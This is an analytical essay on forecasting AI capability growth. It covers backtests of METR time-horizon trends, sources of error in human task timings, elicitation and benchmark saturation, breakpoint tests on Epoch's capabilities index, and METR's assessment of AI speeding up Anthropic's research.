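METR originally estimated in March 2025 that the 50% time horizon doubled every seven months. An estimate based only on 2024 models, also available then, was 143 days. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and extends both rates to the release dates of later models.

| Model | At 207 days per doubling | At 143 days per doubling | Measured |
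|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.2 hours | 5.4 hours | about 12 hours |

Every model did better than both extrapolations. By early October 2026, the slower rate gives about 7 hours and the faster one about 17, while METR measured roughly 40 hours with its newer tasks.

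Part of the gap comes from changes in the tasks. METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2.3 hours on the original suite, not far above what the faster rate predicts. But the choice of suite hardly affects the result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the original tasks was 4.8 hours, still about twice what the seven-month trend predicts. A note by METR (2026) gives horizons about six times as long nine months after the first paper, compared with the 2.4 times that the seven-month trend predicts.

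A more formal backtest found an even larger gap. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a line to the horizons of frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with later models. All eight lay above the line, and the median one had 3.6 times the predicted horizon. They caution that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result.

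An error of this kind is easy to miss if one looks only at the long-run fit. In January 2026 METR described the growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. In one sense it was, because adding the new models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2019 only from 207 days to 196. A few fast months have little effect on a line fitted to seven years of data, but anyone who had used that line to forecast 2026 still made a large error.

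A trend fitted to recent models did better in a later test. Using measurements up to April 2026, Malo and colleagues estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 129 days since 2023. If extended, that trend reaches a 40-hour work week around December 2026, whereas the trend since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. METR reported a horizon of roughly a work week in November 2026, although on different tasks. The recent trend was right to within a month or two, and the long-run trend was about a year late.

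### Why these records do not give a ranking

These results can't sensibly be ranked against each other because they measure error in different ways. The backtest gives errors in percentage points on question-answering tests, the grading of AI 2027 gives a pace averaged over quantities as different as revenue and coding skill, and the time-horizon tests give the ratio of a measured task length to a predicted one.

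Converting errors to calendar time makes a method's error depend on the growth rate it assumes. Claude Opus 4.5 was seven and a half months ahead of the seven-month trend but less than two and a half months ahead of the 143-day trend. On a benchmark near its ceiling, a difference of one or two points can also amount to months.

The forecasts also covered different periods. The backtest ended in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models arrived, so none of its paths were tested on the change in training that followed. The agent forecasts and the original time-horizon trend were. Their underestimates are not independent, because a single acceleration in agents' abilities would make every forecast based on older trends too low.

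Forecast length matters even more. An error of 8 points is poor over two months if scores have barely moved, but would be excellent over three years. The backtest covered a few months, the agent forecasts covered almost a year, and the time-horizon comparisons range from two months to nearly twenty. None of the newer methods has yet been tested over three years or more, the range that matters most for laws and large investments.

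A fair comparison would have every method forecast the same benchmarks for the same dates, using only data available when the forecast was made. It should also include two baselines, one that predicts no change and one that extends the last year's growth, because a complicated method is worth using only if it beats both.

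## How errors in a proxy change the forecast

Nobody can measure a proxy exactly, and the effect of an error on the forecast depends on how the error varies across models. Random errors make the forecast date less certain. An error that affects every model equally moves all the dates by the same amount. An error that grows as models improve changes the slope of the trend, so the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

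### From an error in the proxy to an error in the date

If a proxy grows steadily, a simple division converts an error in its level into time:

shift in date = error in the proxy / growth of the proxy per year

An error in a proxy's starting level shifts the forecast date less when the trend is faster. If the best Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, a rating that is 30 points too high brings the forecast date forward by 0.3 years, or about three and a half months. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by roughly 15 points a year, so an error of 5 points shifts the date by about four months. For time horizons, an error by a factor of 2.3 equals log₂(2.3), or about 1.2 doublings. That shifts the date by a little over four months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and by a little over eight months if it doubles every seven.

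The table applies this to the November figures from Kinniment and colleagues, a time horizon of about 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Error | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 20.3 |
| Every horizon is 2.3 times too long | 11.7 | 24.6 |
| The true doubling time is 4.5 months | 9.3 | 25.4 |

The constant error delays the forecast dates of both milestones by 4.3 months. The error in the slope delays the nearer date by only 1.9 months but the later date by 5.1 months.

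Random errors partly cancel when a forecaster fits a line through several models. Suppose eight models come out two months apart, and each measured horizon has a random error of about half a doubling. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the fitted one will usually fall between 2.8 and 4.9 months. Spreading the same eight models over twice the time narrows the range to between 3.2 and 4.2 months. A longer record therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but it also includes older models that may have followed a slower trend.

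The errors cancel only if they are independent, and the models METR tests all attempt the same tasks. If METR lists a five-hour task at ten hours, every model that solves it gets too much credit. When the mistake is in one of the longest tasks, it raises the scores of only the strongest models, so random errors in task lengths can bias the slope.

A constant error can also cancel out in a two-step forecast. If every Elo rating is 50 points too high, the forecaster fits both the trend and the conversion curve to the same inflated ratings, and the predicted benchmark scores don't change. The error matters only if it affects the two steps differently, for instance because ratings shift after the forecaster has fitted the conversion curve. A constant error doesn't cancel in forecasts of a one-month time horizon, because the target is itself a length of work and there is no second curve to offset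 the error.

### How accurate the human times are

Time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, and METR knows those times only roughly. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts take within a factor of three of the task's true length. Where METR has no successful attempt, it uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those are within a factor of four. Under the same assumptions, averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6, but METR has only estimates for most of its longest tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

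METR's standard analysis treats all these times as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertainty in them affects the time horizons and doubling times. Random error in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals only 14% wider. The shift by a factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier would require a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, and even a 10% change would move the forecast for a one-year horizon by only about two months.

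Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed much longer. In an extreme example from the task author, a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100 would get about the same listed time, presumably because hardly anyone keeps going for 100 hours. At the recent pace, correcting for failures makes every forecast date one to two months earlier.

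METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. If the testers on 30-hour tasks work twice as fast as those on half-hour tasks, someone as skilled as the half-hour testers would need 60 hours for the long tasks. The two task lengths would then be 6.9 doublings apart instead of 5.9, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to about 3.1. Raising it to seven months would take a much larger bias in the opposite direction, with the testers on the long tasks about seven times slower than those on the short ones. That seems unlikely, so the reanalysis is good evidence that growth has been fast, even if the exact rate is uncertain.

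A large bias in the level is more plausible, since METR times people who are new to the material. In the small comparison described earlier, such people were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers. If that gap held for tasks of every length, measuring in maintainers' time would move the forecast date of each milestone 8 to 15 months later at the recent pace of progress.

### Errors that are largest for the best models

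Noise in the human times also biases the top of the scale upward. Many of the tasks with the longest listed times are there partly because their times were overestimated, so an agent that solves them gets too long a horizon.

METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. GPT-5, released six months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 3.6 hours. Between those two models, the horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months without the correction and every five and a half months with it. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR couldn't rule out a correction anywhere between zero and 60%. Still, this is the most worrying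 kind of error for forecasters, because it makes progress look faster just as agents approach the end of the task suite.

The March note also gives the effects of several other choices. The table converts these effects into months of progress, using the figures for Opus 4.6 or for recent models in general.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
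|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | 2.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower | 2.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Noise in human times | About 30% lower | 1.9 months | 3.6 months |

Leaving out the public tasks had such a large effect mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few RE-Bench tasks that its predecessor had often failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. With the public tasks left out and the noise correction applied, the horizon drops to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure but still within the published interval. The drop equals about four months of progress at the recent pace.

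Changing the tasks can also alter the slope. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the measured distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, although the models had not changed. This increase partly explains why the revised suite showed faster growth.

### Curves and yardsticks

An agent's estimated time horizon can fall when the agent improves. When METR altered its data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. METR explains in its note on limitations that an agent's 80% horizon may also fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the fitted curve has only two parameters.

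The 80% horizon also depends on how the forecaster treats differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. The second figure is lower because hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it. If growth is exponential, using the stricter figure delays the forecast dates for a one-month horizon and a 125-year horizon by the same 20 months, as expected from a constant bias.

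Researchers connected with METR disputed the size of the gap. One pointed out that METR's curve already reflects both easy and hard tasks of each length, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures only typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were many times shorter. One likely reason for the difference is that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real variation in difficulty.

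Defining the time horizon differently also changes the slope of the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest task on which an agent is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a change in the agent's performance moves the point where its curve crosses the human curve further than it moves the agent's 50% horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length and a person's fall by 0.3. If the agent's log-odds rise by 0.5 at every length, its 50% horizon doubles, but the crossing point moves by 0.5 / (0.5 − 0.3), or 2.5 doublings. Comparing agents with people is sensible, but an error in the agent's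 curve also moves the crossing point 2.5 times as far as it moves the 50% horizon. The human curve is hard to measure too, since success on a long task depends partly on how long the tester is willing to keep trying.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible one:

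log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ human time)

The function f, which converts human time into difficulty, can bend but never decrease, so longer tasks can't be easier on average. METR had already tried a separate flexible curve for each model, but these predicted no better than the simple formula. Nguyen and Fithian instead used one curve for all the models, so results from both weak and strong models determine its shape.

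Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, which depends on the task's length, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a random component. It allows repeated runs of the same task to have similar results. If the runs were independent, an AI model would pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks.

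To check the fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They repeated this for each group and scored the predictions with four rules, including the Brier score. One of the rules tests the 50% horizon directly, by penalising each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one. Combining the four rules with three ways of weighting the tasks gave twelve comparisons. Both new models did better on all twelve than a version of METR's formula with one slope for all AI models. That version had beaten the original formula on eleven. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

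The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters more for the history of the trend than for today's forecasts, because the best agents passed 30 minutes long ago, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. But nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in the old suite. If ability keeps growing at the pace that has doubled the horizon every 3.6 months, going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon should take 7.4 months. If difficulty rises with task length only a quarter as fast over that range, it would take less than two months, and if it rises twice as fast, almost 15 months. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a straight-line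 model would not reveal such a change.

Their analysis also produced a measure of each model's ability that does not use hours. After rescaling, this measure matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of software ability with somewhat misleading labels on its vertical axis. That supports extending the trend but weakens the claim that a point on it corresponds to a specific length of work.

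### Elicitation as a moving error

The amount of elicitation effort can bias a proxy as much as the choice of tasks. Pimpale and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in their plain scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits. Their low-elicitation forecast rises by roughly one logit a year, so the better scaffold raised the score by more than a year of progress in models would.

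If every score in a trend comes from the same plain scaffold, and better scaffolds would help each model equally, using the plain scaffold makes every forecast date late by the same amount. Mixing scaffolds is more harmful. Suppose one year's best score is 33% with a plain scaffold, and the next year's comes from a good one. If the models improved by one logit and the scaffold added 1.2, the score jumps to 82%. Extending that trend in logits predicts 90% in about four months. If there are no further gains from the scaffold and models keep improving at one logit a year, reaching 90% will take more than eight months.

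Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that their high-elicitation forecasts have this problem because they combine scores from many scaffolds. The measured gap also depends on how much effort people have put into improving agents' scores on a benchmark. The two forecasts for Cybench were only 11 percentage points apart, which they attribute to the much smaller effort on that benchmark. A small gap can therefore mean either that good scaffolds don't help or that nobody has built one.

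### Elo ratings and PC-1 when the scale moves

Because Elo ratings are relative, they may shift between the forecast and the arrival of a new model. In the earlier invented example, 100 rating points corresponded to one logit. If all ratings rise by 50 points after the forecaster has fitted the conversion curve, a model that should score 50% gets a forecast of 62%. Refitting both steps with the new ratings corrects this error.

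A change in what the votes measure is harder to fix. If voters can no longer tell the best models apart on everyday questions, the frontier rating might rise by only 50 points a year instead of 100, even though agents improve as fast as before. A benchmark score that used to require another 200 points would then seem four years away, although agents would reach it in two. Refitting the trend would not help, because the new ratings would no longer reflect how much agents improve.

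PC-1 has a similar problem when scores on its benchmarks approach their maximum. If it gives equal weight to eight benchmarks whose scores have been rising at the same rate, it will rise at a quarter of its old pace once six of them reach their ceilings, even if the models are improving as quickly as ever. The error grows with capability and makes forecasts predict capabilities later than they will arrive. A forecaster can replace the saturated benchmarks, but the new set will have different weights, so the forecaster must rescore the older models before continuing the trend.

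### Estimating one proxy from another

METR's measurements take weeks, so people sometimes estimate a new model's time horizon from its other scores. In February 2026 one forecaster tried this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster first added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's method and recalculated the capability scores, using ten benchmarks that tested agents or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The line fitted the two latest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, very well.

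The method's estimate for Codex agreed with the average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers, 8.7 hours, but its estimate for Opus was much longer than their 7.9 hours. This was mainly because Opus had scored extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the method rated as the hardest benchmark. The two new models had only one benchmark in common, on which Codex led by 65% to 63%. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published only their most flattering scores, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

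Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results, including an exceptional score on ARC-AGI-2. Adding Gemini lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2, so Opus received less credit for its score there. It also raised the estimated difficulty of SWE-bench Pro. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had changed, and Gemini took the lead at 11 hours.

METR later measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the guess of 8.7 hours was about half a doubling too low, or less than two months of progress at the recent pace. That result is respectable, but it is weak evidence about the method, because the forecaster had overruled the method and METR's interval included almost any reasonable guess. The main weakness was that the estimate for Opus depended on so few benchmarks. With only three or four scores per model, one surprising result can change the order of the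 top models.

Other benchmarks may still match the growth rate better than the level. Time horizons estimated from WeirdML have doubled about every five months, but in February they were almost four times as long as METR's. Using them without adjustment would move every forecast milestone about ten months earlier, since a fourfold difference is two doublings.

### Whether scores do more than rank models

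Gregory Lewis, who wrote the essay on AI's missing y-axis, argues that capability scores in general, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, only rank models. If he is right, asking whether AI is improving steadily or accelerating makes little sense. For the question to make sense, a score would have to measure something exactly, and that thing would have to be nearly identical to the ability people care about. Lewis compares this with football, where a stopwatch measures running speed exactly, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at the game.

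Lewis points out that replacing each model's ECI score with its rank leaves the chart looking much the same, with a correlation of about 0.97. But rank is a bad measure of the speed of progress, because a company could climb a hundred places by releasing one large improvement as a hundred small ones.

Lewis argues that the objection applies to the time horizon too, even though hours are a real unit, because the logarithm of the horizon rises almost in a straight line with the raw share of METR's tasks that a model solves. The horizon doubles for about every 6 percentage points. Studies of test takers also suggest that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. The exponential growth in the chart may therefore reflect how human working times behave more than how AI improves. Taking hours literally as capability would also imply that the update from Opus 4.5, with a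 horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with one of 719, was a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Lewis also suggests that the acceleration of 2024 might partly be an artefact of the benchmarks. Those released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and more of them test the kind of reasoning that new models were trained for. METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up once models reached them. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

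One reader asked how the choice of curve could be a minor issue when the rest of the argument seemed to depend on it. Lewis answered that long distances measured with many unevenly marked rulers still come out roughly right, but only if all the rulers are equally long. For benchmarks, this means that the same curve shape must fit every one. Ho and colleagues make that assumption, and Lewis doubts it. The reader also asked what empirical test could settle the matter, which is a fair challenge because different scales can fit the same scores equally well. Another reader argued that strong correlations between benchmarks show that they measure something real. Lewis partly agreed, but said that this supports only the ranking. A third reader thought it was better that no perfect measure exists, because companies would train their models to score well on it.

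The argument is stronger against claims about the size of an improvement than against forecasts of dates. Whether a model has passed a threshold depends only on order, so changing the scale cannot change the date it passed. Forecasts of future dates do depend on the scale. The best horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 40 hours in the ten and a half months between Opus 4.5 and the November measurement. If growth continues at the same number of hours per month, the horizon reaches a work month in late 2029, while at the same doubling time it reaches a work month in mid-2027.

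Forecasters can choose between the scales by checking which one would have predicted later models from earlier ones, without deciding which shows true capability. A straight line in hours does very badly on this test, fitting almost none of the 3,300-fold growth in the horizon between GPT-2 and o3. The logarithmic scale has done much better, though its forecasts have often been too low.

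## Whether past growth rates will hold

Even on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster has to decide how much past data to extrapolate from. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. The table shows what the time horizon would be at the end of December 2026, after thirteen more months of growth.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 13 months | Horizon after 26 months |
|---|---|---|
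| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 18 hours | 65 hours |
| 4 months (close to the trend since 2023) | 48 hours | 450 hours |
| 3.6 months (the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November) | 61 hours | 750 hours |

All three rates come from the same organisation's measurements.

### The choice of period

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt had earlier thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by that month, but GPT-5 fell far short of it. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

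A growth rate for a single year depends heavily on the model it is measured from. In METR's original figures, as Epoch AI lists them, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 8.6 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, has a horizon of 39 minutes, which is one doubling every 185 days. Starting instead from Claude 3 Opus, which came out in February 2024 with a horizon of 6.4 minutes, gives one doubling every 112 days.

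Whether to reduce this noise by including earlier years depends on whether the pace really changed, which is something a forecaster can test.

### How a breakpoint is tested

Epoch AI ran such a test on its capabilities index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to those 17 scores:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

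The slope is b before the date T and b + c after it. The program tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison has to charge for the extra parameters. Two common formulas do this:

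AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted line. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The bend adds two parameters, which raise AIC by 4 points and BIC by 5.7, but the better fit lowers both by about 9. Overall, adding the bend lowers AIC by 5.2 (from 48.8 to 43.6) and BIC by 3.4 (from 50.4 to 47.0).

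With only 17 points, the evidence for that result is good but not overwhelming. When Epoch AI resampled the points at random, with repeats, the straight line still had the better BIC about a fifth of the time. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Trying thousands of dates also makes a good fit by chance more likely than a penalty for one extra parameter accounts for. The early slope depends partly on poorly measured models. GPT-3.5's score of 119, for example, has an interval from 104 to 122. However, Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

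Epoch AI found a similar change in METR's time horizons, where growth became 40% faster in October 2024. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

### Reasoning models and the four-metric test

A newer analysis by Epoch AI sorts models by type instead of searching for a date. The best score among reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The sorting is crude, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

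In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the other line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The change in 2024 was therefore a jump as well as a steeper slope.

In an April 2026 report on four measures, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. It backtested each curve on expanding windows of data, scoring predictions for the six months after each window. For the capabilities index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

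Several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data can't establish the present growth rate precisely. All three measures that sped up also consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The case for an acceleration in 2024 is strong for that kind of work, but there is much less evidence about other kinds.

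### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small part of training. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and infers from a slide shown at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 that the figure for that model was about 100%. If pretraining stays fixed at 1 unit of compute, this tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute only from 1.1 units to 2, but another tenfold increase would raise it to 11. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the company's whole supply of compute.

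dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, suspects that the share is already so high that it may be impossible to double again. If the expansion of reinforcement learning caused most of the recent acceleration, growth should then fall back towards its older rate.

The supply of compute could also grow more slowly. Under the proportional model described earlier, halving the growth of compute doubles the doubling time, from 3.6 months to 7.2. A one-month horizon would then arrive around the end of 2027 instead of the middle of the year. The cost of running agents for research could limit growth too. dprkay estimates that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using at least $7,500 of it a day in August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.9 million a year at list prices. Even if the real cost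 is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings seem affordable.

Companies might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki has proposed that each company adopt limits on capability and cross each one only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal with reservations. Past trends do not include the effect of such a policy.

The physical arguments for a slowdown are sound, but they don't show when it will happen. A company can also get more out of the same compute by improving its methods. The time horizon has not slowed so far and kept doubling about every 3.6 months through 2026. A forecaster who had assumed an early return to doubling every seven months would have been badly wrong.

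### Reasons to expect steady growth

Since September 2024 the capabilities index has risen in close to a straight line, at 14 points a year, although companies have changed their training methods a great deal. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and the line that Epoch AI fitted to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models gives 162.0 for that date. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as Epoch AI found when the index launched, then this rate means a doubling every 4.3 months, which is fairly close to METR's direct measurement.

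Benchmark scores may follow a straight line partly because of how people build benchmarks. dprkay points out that benchmark makers respond to the latest models and companies train for the latest benchmarks, which could push scores towards a straight line regardless of the models' real progress.

Steady growth at the recent rate is still the best starting point for a forecast of about a year, because it doesn't require guessing when a limit will take effect or a feedback loop will begin. It is a much weaker basis for a three-year forecast. The rate has changed once since 2023, and a forecaster who assumed steady growth in early 2024 would have missed the change.

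### Human success also falls with task length

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted growth curves of several shapes to METR's results and found that the data did not clearly favour any of them. The measurements are therefore compatible with faster-than-exponential growth, and one argument for such growth comes from comparing agents with people.

A formula shows how fast the human-relative horizon, the point where the agent's success curve crosses the human one, can grow. If an agent's log-odds are a − bx and a person's are h − gx, with x counting doublings of task length from one minute, the curves cross at:

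x = (a − h) / (b − g)

If the agent's general level a rises steadily and nothing else changes, this horizon grows exponentially. If its slope b also falls towards the human slope g, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the horizon grows much faster. The next table uses invented numbers, with a − h = 1 and g = 0.3.

| Agent's slope (b) | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 minutes |
| 0.4 | 17 hours |
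| 0.35 | almost 9 work years |
| 0.3 | no limit |

At a slope of 0.3, the agent is more reliable than the person at every task length. An agent with finite ability can have an infinite horizon of this kind as long as its reliability falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer. Engineers could plausibly achieve this.

However, METR's early data show that b can't have fallen much between 2019 and early 2025. A falling b would have widened the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, but the two horizons grew at almost the same rate. The argument is a good reason to allow for very fast growth later, but it doesn't explain the recent acceleration.

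### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI systems that speed up AI research could also make growth faster than exponential. The most direct public evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

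METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is mainly Anthropic's AECI scores.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
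| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taking 80% of the 0.9 increase gives a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November update. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

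Outsiders can't check the most important steps because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public data alone support some acceleration, but they don't identify its cause.

Anthropic's statements are also mixed. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expects from future models, not what it had observed. A document dated 9 November said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. METR (2026) had earlier judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in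 Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling would imply

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more productive researchers must be if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

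Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling output through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates the labour increase needed today at tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. This agreement is weak evidence, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them and a different assumption about experiments would greatly change the estimate.

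If better AI speeds up researchers and faster research produces better AI, the acceleration compounds. A simple extrapolation by Cotra reaches superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration could fade. Because ideas get harder to find, AI must speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. If that speedup levelled off at tenfold, progress would slow down again.

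### A jump or a steeper slope

A single unusually good model can at first look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. If it jumps 5 points once and then continues at the old pace, it gains 10 points in four months, the same as if its pace had doubled without a jump. After a year, the gains are 20 points with the jump and 30 with the doubled pace, and after two years they are 35 and 60.

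Anthropic's first analysis of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a few recent models are weak evidence about growth rates. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the trend was 1.86 times as steep after the breakpoint as before it if the breakpoint was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep if it was placed at Opus 4.6, which was released ten weeks later.

Epoch AI's public scores have the same weakness. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the rate is 16 points a year. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on Fable 5, which belongs to the same class as Mythos.

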